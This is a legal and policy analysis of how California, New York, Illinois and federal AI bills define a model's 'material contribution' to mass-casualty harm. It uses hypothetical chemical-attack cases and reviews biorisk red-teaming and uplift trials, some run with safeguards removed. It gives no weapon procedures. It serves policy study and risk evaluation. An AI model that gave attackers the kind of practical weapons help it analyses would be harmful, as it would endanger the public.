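For weapons, the definition requires both that the developer's activity contribute materially to the harm and that the model have given expert-level assistance. The California Legislature did not define "expert-level."

Suppose a man planning a chemical attack already has a sound recipe and the right materials, but his pump leaks. No manual covers his improvised equipment, though a good laboratory technician could work out the fault. He describes the problem to a chatbot, which identifies a worn seal, and the next day he releases the gas, killing people. The chatbot's answer may well be a but-for cause of the deaths, and it is certainly a material contribution, but most people would not call pump repair expertise in chemical weapons.

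The best clue to the meaning of "materially contribute" comes from a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee wrote that, before frontier models, each listed kind of conduct "would have required expert-level knowledge." It contrasted a search engine that points people to information about deadly pathogens with a model that combines the information and guides a user through making a new pathogen. This explanation followed the advice of the working group Newsom had set up after the veto, which had urged legislators to focus on marginal risk.

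On this view, "expert-level" serves some of the same purpose as the comparison in SB 1047's early drafts, but it measures the help against a fixed level rather than by the difference the help made. This is easier to test. Evaluators can ask specialists whether a model's answers are as good as a colleague's, and don't have to estimate how many attacks would succeed without a chatbot. The standard also stays the same when a rival releases a better model. Its weakness is that the difference an answer makes doesn't always match the expertise behind it, as in the worn seal example.

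A single answer of that kind probably fails the filter. The result changes if the chatbot helps fix one practical fault after another for weeks. None of the answers needs an expert on its own, but much of an experienced specialist's work in supervising a beginner is choosing the right answer each time and knowing which fault to look for next. "Assistance" can easily refer to the whole exchange, so a developer should judge the conversation rather than each answer.

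There is a good argument for reading "expert-level" even more broadly. A press release on the California State Senate's website quotes the working group's finding that evidence of models contributing to "weapons risks for novices" had grown. A novice is likely to fail at the practical tasks that a technician finds easy, so if help with those tasks never counts, the definition leaves out much of the help that novices need most. But the drafters must have meant "expert-level" to exclude something, and the isolated practical tip is the obvious candidate.

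Expert-level assistance is also not enough if it contributes nothing to the attack. For example, a group's own chemists might ask a model to review their plan and receive an excellent review that contains nothing new to them.

### From the July draft to three state laws

The March 2025 version of SB 53 protected employees who reported "critical risks" and included plans for a public computing cluster, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Wiener's July 8 amendments added duties for developers and the definition of catastrophic risk. That version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described for a July 16 hearing, already contained "foreseeable and material risk" and "materially contribute." Both phrases survived three more rounds of amendments, though most of the wording around them changed.

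| | July 8, 2025 | September 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People dead or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Property | "damage to rights in money or property" | "damage to, or loss of, property," not counting lost share value |
| Event | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" |
| The model's part | The event involves a "dangerous capability" | The event involves a model "doing" a listed thing |
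| Weapons | "expert-level assistance" | The same |
| Cyberattacks | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, "with limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |

The committee presented the September changes as concessions to opponents, and most of them narrowed the bill. Under the July text, three poisonings by one gang could count together as a scheme, but the September changes removed that possibility. The new cyberattack wording excluded more. If a hacker uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down hospitals across the state, the July text covers the chatbot's help, but the final text does not, because the hacker is directing the attack. The lower casualty threshold, however, widened the definition.

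According to LegiScan, the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 in its final vote on September 13.

New York's *A. 9449* repeats California's definition but spells out "fifty" as a word. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment to SB 315 with the same definition on May 11, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The definition was kept in the final act, which Governor Pritzker signed that July. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

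A developer can therefore prepare one risk assessment for all three states. But the states' courts may interpret the same wording differently, because each will start from its own state's law of causation and none has to follow another's.

### The FRONTIER Act bill's changes

In the U.S. House of Representatives text of July 2026, the sponsors kept "materially contribute" and the thresholds but rewrote the weapons item. They replaced "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available" and added cyber weapons to the list. The bill does not define "cyber weapon," but software written to shut down hospitals would surely qualify.

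| What the chatbot does | Material contribution? | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches a beginner through weeks of failed attempts at a chemical weapon | Yes | Probably covers it | Probably covers it |
| Identifies the worn seal and gives no other help | Yes | Probably does not cover it | Covers it if such help is not publicly available |
| Gives a group's own chemists an expert review that tells them nothing new | No | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |
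| Writes attack software for a hacker who runs the attack himself | Yes | Does not cover it | Covers it if the help is not publicly available |

The federal wording handles the worn seal case better, because how much skill an answer took matters less than whether the attacker could have got it elsewhere. It also restores much of what California lost when it dropped "assist in a cyberattack." But the result now depends entirely on public availability, and the bill doesn't make clear whether help counts as publicly available when a rival's chatbot offers it too.

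The definition would also have more legal force in the federal bill, because section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary would have to explain the order's factual basis in writing and could limit the order to particular users or purposes. A licensed outside organization that found an imminent risk at a very large developer would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

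The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." This is loose drafting because a risk can be present today even if the attack is years away. Read literally, the definition would justify an emergency order for almost any catastrophic risk. A court would probably give "imminent" its usual meaning and require the harm itself to be close, but the sponsors could easily have written that requirement into the bill.

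### What the definition triggers

The three state laws mainly require developers to document and report catastrophic risks. Large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risk and decide whether to release a model. When they release one, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties than in these duties, according to the texts from AGORA, the New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly.

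| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

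None of the three laws forbids a release based on the results of an assessment. The first drafts of SB 1047 called for developers to rule out a hazardous capability, and the final bill barred releases that carried an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a company can conclude that its model would materially contribute to a mass-casualty attack, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allows this. Victims could still sue the company for negligence.

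The July draft would have required a developer to publish its reasons for going ahead with a release that would pose a catastrophic risk. The Legislature removed that requirement by September, perhaps because no company would want to write such an explanation.

The binding limits are therefore the ones that developers set for themselves. If a company's framework promises to withhold any model above a certain level of danger, releasing one breaks the law, but the same release would not break the law for a company that made no such promise. This gives developers a reason to make vague promises, though customers, employees and competitors' frameworks may encourage more specific ones.

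A company also has to be careful about denying a catastrophic risk, because the state can penalize materially false statements about such risks. The company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the company in the three-batch case had assumed that "materially contribute" means but-for causation and had reported no catastrophic risk from such attacks. A court might reject that interpretation but still find the statement reasonable, because there is little law on the phrase.

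The definition of catastrophic risk determines part of what developers must report after an attack. A critical safety incident includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk," so the harm must come from a risk that was foreseeable and material beforehand. Other kinds of incident have simpler causal tests and no fifty-person threshold. A theft of model weights counts if it "results in death or bodily injury," and a loss of control counts if it causes either. The FRONTIER Act bill drops the injury requirement from both, so a developer would have to report a stolen or uncontrolled model even if no one had been hurt.

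In the case of the two chatbots and the missing notes, each company would probably have reason to believe that its model had contributed, so it would have to report within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In California, a company could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident while it was unclear which chatbot's answer the man had followed.

The definition also affects whistleblowers. The July draft protected employees who reported that a developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk." The final text requires that a catastrophic risk create "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety." According to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Wiener made or accepted amendments that weakened these protections while bargaining with industry in the last weeks before passage.

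Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that an employee would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, and that a good-faith belief would not be enough. This is partly right, because an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, which is more than an honest belief but much less than proof. Still, an employee who has seen one alarming test result may find it hard to judge whether the model would contribute materially to an attack, or whether more than fifty people would be hurt.

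### Where official interpretations could come from

California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear, so the committee's explanation of "expert-level" could carry some weight. That explanation does not cover how large a contribution must be. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The rulemaking section of New York's act may allow the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to clarify "materially contribute."

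Incident reports are unlikely to help outsiders much, because all three states exempt them from public records laws and publish only anonymous, combined information. California's annual summaries begin in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A developer could tell a state agency that its model had not materially contributed to an attack, and the public might never learn of the argument. A lawsuit by an attorney general would reveal more, particularly if the sides disagreed about whether an incident met the definition.

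## What a developer must show under each wording

States keep incident reports confidential, so most public evidence of how much a model could contribute to an attack comes from developers' pre-release tests. SB 1047 specified what those tests had to establish and what records developers had to keep. The laws now in force leave most of these decisions to developers.

### The assessment, the records and attribution

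Under SB 1047's final text, a developer had to assess a covered model before releasing it or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company would therefore have had to finish the assessment before its own staff could use a new model for ordinary work.

The question was whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The California Legislature did not explain "reasonably," which might refer to how reliable the model has to be. If a chatbot correctly describes the missing step in a man's plan for a gas attack in only one conversation out of fifty, it is capable of helping him, but perhaps not reasonably capable. The word might instead refer to the test conditions, allowing a developer to ignore scenarios that require twenty experts and unlimited money. The second reading suits a law about mass casualties better,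 because an attacker can ask the same question fifty times and try out the answers.

The developer also had to record its tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure." It had to keep the records for as long as the model was available, plus five years, but did not have to publish them. This was sensible because a full description of a weapons test could help an attacker. The annual outside auditor would have had access to unredacted material, so at least one outsider could have checked the company's testing.

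Such records are most useful after something goes wrong. Suppose a company concluded that its chatbot gave no useful help with poison gas, but an investigator repeats the test and gets the missing step on the third question. The records would help the investigator decide whether the company had tested carelessly or been unlucky.

Another duty was about proving causation afterwards. The developer had to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible," that the actions of a model and its derivatives, and any critical harms resulting from them, could be "accurately and reliably attributed to them." The obvious way for a company that runs a model on its own servers to comply is to log what users ask and what the model does. Even if the man had destroyed his notes, the logs could show whether and when he got his missing step from the chatbot. A developer that publishes a model's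 weights has no logs of what strangers do with their copies. It might be able to put a hidden mark in the model's output, but somebody could train the mark away.

The March 2024 draft required developers to make harms traceable to the model "and any user responsible," according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final text does not mention the user. Leaving the user out is better for privacy, but when a person carries out the attack, it is hard to attribute the harm to a model without knowing which conversations were that person's. The final text also refers to the model's "actions," a word that fits an agent shutting down a power grid better than a chatbot giving advice, although a court would probably have counted an answer as an action.

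### From excluding a danger to taking care

Under the March draft, a developer was exempt from most duties if it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. Under the final text, no test result could release a developer from its duties, and a bad result alone was not a violation. A clean result was also not enough to show reasonable care, which required measures such as safeguards suited to the dangers the developer had found and a yearly review of the model's capabilities and protections.

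The final bill also required each developer to assess, in its yearly statement to the Attorney General, the risk that following its own safety protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent a critical harm.

Suppose two companies each give thirty beginners a harmless task that resembles making poison gas, and nobody succeeds with either company's model. The first company stops there. The second notices that its testers all failed at the same step, brings in a chemist to question the model more skillfully, and finds that the model can explain that step. Because of this finding, the second company could no longer have claimed the exemption under the March draft, but under the final text it has a much better claim than the first to have taken reasonable care, provided it builds safeguards to address what it found.

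SB 53 requires less. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a large developer's published summary of its risk assessments must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The summary can appear in a system card, the document companies already publish with new models. The law does not specify any kind of test or require records detailed enough for others to repeat one.

### Tests, experts and trials

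Developers rely on several kinds of evidence, which bear on different causal questions.

| Evidence | Question it helps answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | Does the model have the knowledge or skill? | Whether a person could make use of it |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help | How good is the help, compared with an expert's? | What a beginner would do with it |
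| Controlled uplift trials | How much better do people do with the model than without it? | How many people would attempt an attack, and how real attackers would do |
| Logs and chat histories after an attack | Did the model help this attacker? | What he would have done without it |

Capability tests match SB 1047's "reasonably capable" most closely and are the cheapest to run. Anthropic explains in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that most of its tests are meant to rule out a danger. If a model does badly on a test that any dangerous model should pass, the company can conclude that the model is below the threshold. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold is harder and usually takes a trial with people.

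A test that can only rule out a danger becomes useless once models score well on it. Experts average about 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten that average, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent, according to Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for that model. Such a result removes a reason to think the model is safe, but it does not show that a beginner could make anything with the model's help. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that the tests in use when it was written showed that AI-assisted biological weapons were plausible, but gave no strong evidence that amateurs could build them, partly because the tests did not measure the physical difficulties.

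Red-teaming is better suited to SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance." In April 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate Claude Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means few experts in the world could do as well. The median score was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

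A rating of 3 almost by definition means expert-level help, the wording in SB 53, so the median expert put Mythos Preview just below the statutory standard. But the raters were specialists judging how much the model helped them personally. Several remarked that it helps most where the user knows least, so a beginner might get more from it than they did, but a beginner is also less likely to notice its mistakes. Anthropic found that knowledgeable users of Mythos 5.1 tended to catch the model's errors, while others carried them into their plans.

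Experts can also disagree widely. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, and a third gave it a 0. A company that had hired only one chemist could have reached either conclusion. This is especially a problem for a case like the railway station, because the main published uplift trials are about biology, and for chemical weapons Anthropic has relied mostly on a handful of experts.

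### What the uplift trials have found

Only a trial with a comparison group measures counterfactual uplift directly. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* credited one of seven leading companies, Anthropic, with such a trial. It listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which came from outside the companies.

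| Trial or exercise | Participants | Compared with | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, planning a biological attack, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | A group with basic internet resources | 63% of the marks, against 25% |
| Mid-2025 models, laboratory work, 2025 | 153 beginners | A group with the internet but no AI tools | 5.2% finished the main tasks, against 6.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, written protocol for a virus, 2026 | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | A group with the internet only | 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, significantly better than the comparison group |
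| Claude Mythos 5.1, defending a crop against disease, 2026 | 5 biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Specialists compared with generalists, all using the model | Graders could not reliably tell them apart |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, research scenarios, 2026 | 16 in each of two scenarios | Estimates of the work without the model | 15 working days to reproduce what took 16 hours |

In the Opus 4 trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had removed the model's safeguards, so the result reflects the model's capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. The group with the model scored 2.53 times as high as the group without it. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant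 risk.

Anthropic judged the ratio of 2.53 too close to the 2.8 limit and released the model with stricter protections as a precaution, though a company could have treated it as a pass. Anthropic was right to be cautious, because the ratio is very imprecise. Each average has a margin of 13 points. If that is the spread between participants, a rough 95 percent range for the ratio is 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the uncertainty in the averages, the ratio could be from 1.3 to more than 6. Both ranges include the limit.

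The upper threshold was also impossible to reach. The comparison group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone in the other group would have scored only four times as high. A ratio is a poor measure when the comparison group already does fairly well.

The marks also don't measure the chance that an attack would succeed. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, with or without the model. Someone whose plan scores 63 percent may be no closer to killing anyone than someone whose plan scores 25 percent, or may be one correction away. The trial shows that Opus 4 greatly improved people's plans, but not how much it would have increased the number of successful attacks.

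Hong and colleagues tested whether better advice leads to better laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to leading chatbots and blocked AI tools for the rest, including the AI summaries in search results, so the comparison group roughly matched the baseline in SB 53's public-information exclusion.

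Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. People with chatbots succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

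Even this trial had too few successes to settle the main question. The researchers had planned for 19 percent of the comparison group to finish, but only about 7 percent did. At that rate, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial does not show how many beginners would complete a whole project alone.

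The result has also become dated quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had counted 56 people with chatbots as choosing the right ingredients for one task, but only 12 of them completed it, which suggested a lack of practical skill. Many of the 56, however, had requested the right ingredients along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right ingredients and the right method, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41 percent, not 21 percent. Bad advice from the chatbots explained some of the failures, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A developer that cited the 2025 trial as evidence that its new model gives beginners little help would have a weak case for reasonable care.

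The 2026 system cards contain smaller studies of stronger models, mostly with trained biologists. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. The worse result for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5 probably reflects small groups and different conditions, since the Opus 4.5 participants had an extra day in which to use their hours. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, but even the best protocol with Mythos Preview had two critical failures.

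The crop disease exercise for Mythos 5.1 had no control group working without the model. Seven of nine participants told Anthropic that the task would have been impossible without it, but people are not very good at judging what they could have done with other tools. In the laboratory trial, participants without chatbots came to rate them as more useful, while those who used them came to rate them as less useful.

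The newest figures, from November 2026, have a similar weakness. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that graders thought it would take 15 working days to reproduce participants' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, or two working days, so the model apparently made them about seven times as fast. That would matter under a test of whether an attack is "more difficult" without the model. But these are estimates, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the added speed contributes little to an attack.

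### Why small trials miss rare successes

A trial with a dozen people can show a large average improvement, but it reveals almost nothing about rare successes. If none of the twelve participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is 1 percent, a trial of twelve has an 89 percent chance of producing no successes. At that rate, a thousand people attempting an attack would produce ten successful attacks on average.

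Detecting a difference between two low rates is even harder. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 percent to 5 percent, a trial needs nearly 600 people in each group, and for a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent it needs about 2,300. No company has published a trial of that size, and a laboratory trial that large would be extremely expensive.

One remedy is to test each step separately. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a beginner has a 50 percent chance at each without the model and 70 percent with it. His chance of completing all five rises from 3 percent to 17 percent, more than five times as high. Detecting the improvement at a single step takes only about 90 people in each group.

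The multiplication assumes the steps are independent, but they may not be. The same talented people may succeed at every step, and the model may help with easy steps but not with the one that stops most attackers. Hong and colleagues estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times for a typical task, but only about 1.3 times for completing all three main tasks, so the gains did not multiply. A developer that tests single steps should therefore also test some people on the whole sequence.

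The result also depends on who takes part. A determined attacker may work for a year and needs to succeed only once, whereas volunteers stop after four hours and have no reason to persist with a task they find hopeless.

These limits make it nearly impossible for a developer to show that it has excluded a danger. A developer that has to take reasonable care has reason to combine several kinds of evidence, report the uncertainty and build safeguards before the evidence is conclusive. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, calls for larger trials with people and independent risk assessments.

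### The companies' own thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to set thresholds but does not specify how, so much of what the statute leaves open depends on the companies' own wording. Their causal tests differ from one another in the same ways the bills do.

A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The wording contains no comparison, but Anthropic added one in its testing. For both Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, it measured the help against what people could do with tools available in 2023, a baseline that does not rise when a rival releases a better model. Anthropic says it gives the comparison group in its planning trials internet access because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to a chatbot.

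The higher threshold covers new weapons worse than anything in the past. Until this summer, it too depended on whether a model could "significantly help," in this case groups such as moderately funded teams with expert support. In April, Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met it, simply because they make people more productive. The company said this was not the danger it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the wording.

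Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold. The Mythos 5.1 system card describes it as whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to such weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. The test is counterfactual because it depends on what the team would have to do without the model.

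The new wording is an improvement because it excludes ordinary office help. But the words "currently" and "otherwise" could again let the baseline rise as rival models improve. If a rival's model can already replace the specialist, the team would not otherwise need to recruit one, and scarce expertise would no longer be the main barrier. Anthropic surely does not intend this result, and could prevent it by fixing the comparison at 2023 here as well. The threshold also has no number. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross it, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would cross it.

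OpenAI's "High" level for biology is worded as a counterfactual test. It is closest to Anthropic's lower threshold because both concern beginners. A model that saves a professional chemist months of work but is too technical for a beginner would meet neither threshold.

A company also has to distinguish a dangerous capability from a dangerous release. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, although this is not certain, and concludes that its safeguards keep the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible." Under SB 1047, the first finding would have settled the question of capability, and the second would have been relevant to whether the release was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the company would have to decide whether such a risk is "material," which it may well be if the possible catastrophe is a pandemic.

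### One case under every wording

Suppose a company is about to release a new covered model and wants to know whether the model would help beginners make poison gas. It recruits 4,000 beginners, far more than any real trial has had, and gives them a harmless task of the same difficulty. It splits them into four groups of 1,000, all with web access. The first group has no AI, the second has a small free chatbot, the third has a rival's large model, and the fourth has the new model with its safeguards switched off. In the fourth group, 80 people succeed.

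The company expects ten serious attempts a year, each of which would kill 120 people if it succeeded. In separate tests, the safeguards stop nine out of ten attackers, and those nine then do as well as they would have without the new model. Specialists compare the model's help to a knowledgeable colleague's, and no public source contains the advice that mattered most.

| What the comparison group has | Successes per 1,000 | Difference the new model makes | Share of successes owed to it | Extra attacks with safeguards on |
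|---|---|---|---|---|
| The web but no AI | 20 | 6 points | 75% | One every 17 years |
| The web and a small free chatbot | 30 | 5 points | 63% | One every 20 years |
| The web and a rival's large model | 70 | 1 point | 13% | One every 100 years |

The model's apparent contribution varies sixfold depending on the baseline, although its abilities stay the same. Even with 1,000 people in each group, the one-point difference from the rival's model could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that.

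| Wording | What the developer must show | Evidence that would do it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024: "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | That it can reasonably exclude a significant gap | A large trial in which the new model barely beats the small chatbot | Its own trial, which found a gap of 5 points; the comparison leaves out the rival's model |
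| SB 1047, June 5, 2024: the same, but exempt models stay in the comparison | That it has reasonable assurance of no significant gap | Proof that the rival's model is exempt, which would cut the gap to 1 point | The rival's own 4-point lead over the small chatbot, which should cost it the exemption |
| SB 1047, later in June 2024: "caused or enabled" | Reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of even slight help | Strong results from the safeguard tests | A foreseeable misuse that it ignored because the model's help was minor |
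| SB 1047, final: "caused or materially enabled" | A rigorous assessment, and reasonable care over the remaining risk | Replicable records of the trial and of the safeguard tests | A well-known trick that it never tested, or far better safeguards at similar companies |
| RAISE Act, March 2025: "substantially easier or more likely" | That the model does not make an attack much easier or likelier | The 1-point difference from the rival's model | A court that leaves AI out of the baseline, which makes the difference 6 points |
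| RAISE Act, June 2025: "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" | That an attack would not count as a critical harm, or that the risk is reasonable | The low success rate, if "probable" means likely | The broader reading, under which a gas attack is the kind of event to guard against |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315: "materially contribute" | An honest assessment, with a published summary | The trial, the specialists' ratings and the safeguard tests | For a claim of no catastrophic risk, the specialists' ratings and the 6-point difference |
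| FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026: "materially contribute," with help "not publicly available" | The same; for the largest developers, outside organizations also weigh the benefits against the risk | The same, plus evidence of what help the public already has | For a claim that the help is already public, a ruling that a rival's chatbot does not count |
| Illinois SB 3444: "caused or materially enabled," as a shield | After an attack, that the model *did* materially enable it, and that the company published and followed a protocol | Its own trial, in which 60 of 80 successes depended on the model | Proof of recklessness |

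The March 2024 draft is the strictest for this company, because the size of the gap alone decides whether it avoids the main duties. The final SB 1047 might have allowed the release. A court would have had to decide whether one extra attack every twenty years, or about six expected deaths a year, was a reasonable risk given the company's care and the safeguards available. Under SB 53, the company can release the model if its own framework allows it, but reporting that it had found no catastrophic risk would be very unwise.

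In California, the company's lawyers would emphasize the one-point difference from the rival's model. Had Illinois passed SB 3444, the company would have been immune there only if its model enabled the attack, so its lawyers would have cited the six-point difference to prove that it did. The victims' lawyers could have used the same trial to argue that the company knew what its model could do and was reckless to release it.

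Specialists' ratings and uplift figures can also conflict. Suppose the specialists had rated the help as expert-level, but the people with the new model had done no better than those with only the web. The company would have good evidence for an exemption under the March 2024 draft, but under SB 53 it would have to explain why expert-level help made no difference. It might have a good explanation if the beginners all failed at a physical task on which advice is useless, but not if they were given only an afternoon.

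### Generous baselines and harmless help

The main argument against counterfactual wording is that developers choose the comparison. The company in the example could test only against the rival's model and truthfully report a difference of one point. It could also recruit trained chemists, most of whom would succeed without help, or set a time limit so short that everyone fails. Each of these choices would shrink the measured uplift without making the model safer.

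A small sample has the same effect. With only twenty people in each group, the company would probably have found no significant difference and could have announced this as good news. Hong and colleagues reported that their result did not exclude a large effect, but a company eager to release a model might quote only the headline finding.

Lawmakers can fix most of this by specifying the baseline and requiring developers to use the upper end of the uncertainty range. Under such a rule, a company with the laboratory trial's results would have to plan for an uplift of 2.62 times, not 0.79. Small trials leave a wider range, which would count against a developer, so companies would have a reason to pay for larger ones. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to recreate over time. Participants in 2026 have learned things from chatbots that they cannot forget, and many web pages contain AI output.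 Even in the 2025 trial, four people in the comparison group reported occasionally using AI tools to study.

The opposing argument is that a causal test covers harmless help, such as keeping a terrorist group's accounts, unless it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the help. Words like "materially" and "significantly" are supposed to exclude such cases, but people applying them usually end up making that comparison. Anthropic's decision to rewrite its higher threshold as a counterfactual test is good evidence for this.

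The second argument establishes that a comparison is hard to avoid, but not that developers should choose it. If a law doesn't specify one, the company that designs the trial will choose it, or a court will years later. It would be better for the legislature to choose, and the baseline in SB 53's public-information exclusion is close to a good choice, though it applies only to information. If it also applied to "materially contribute," the company in the example would have to report the six-point difference. The group that used a model only for its accounts would not count against the developer, because ordinary software could have done the same work.

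Such a rule would sometimes require precautions that achieve little. In the example, if the rival's model stays on sale without safeguards, blocking the same help in the new model prevents only about one attack in a hundred years. But the rival would have to report a difference of five points under the same rule.
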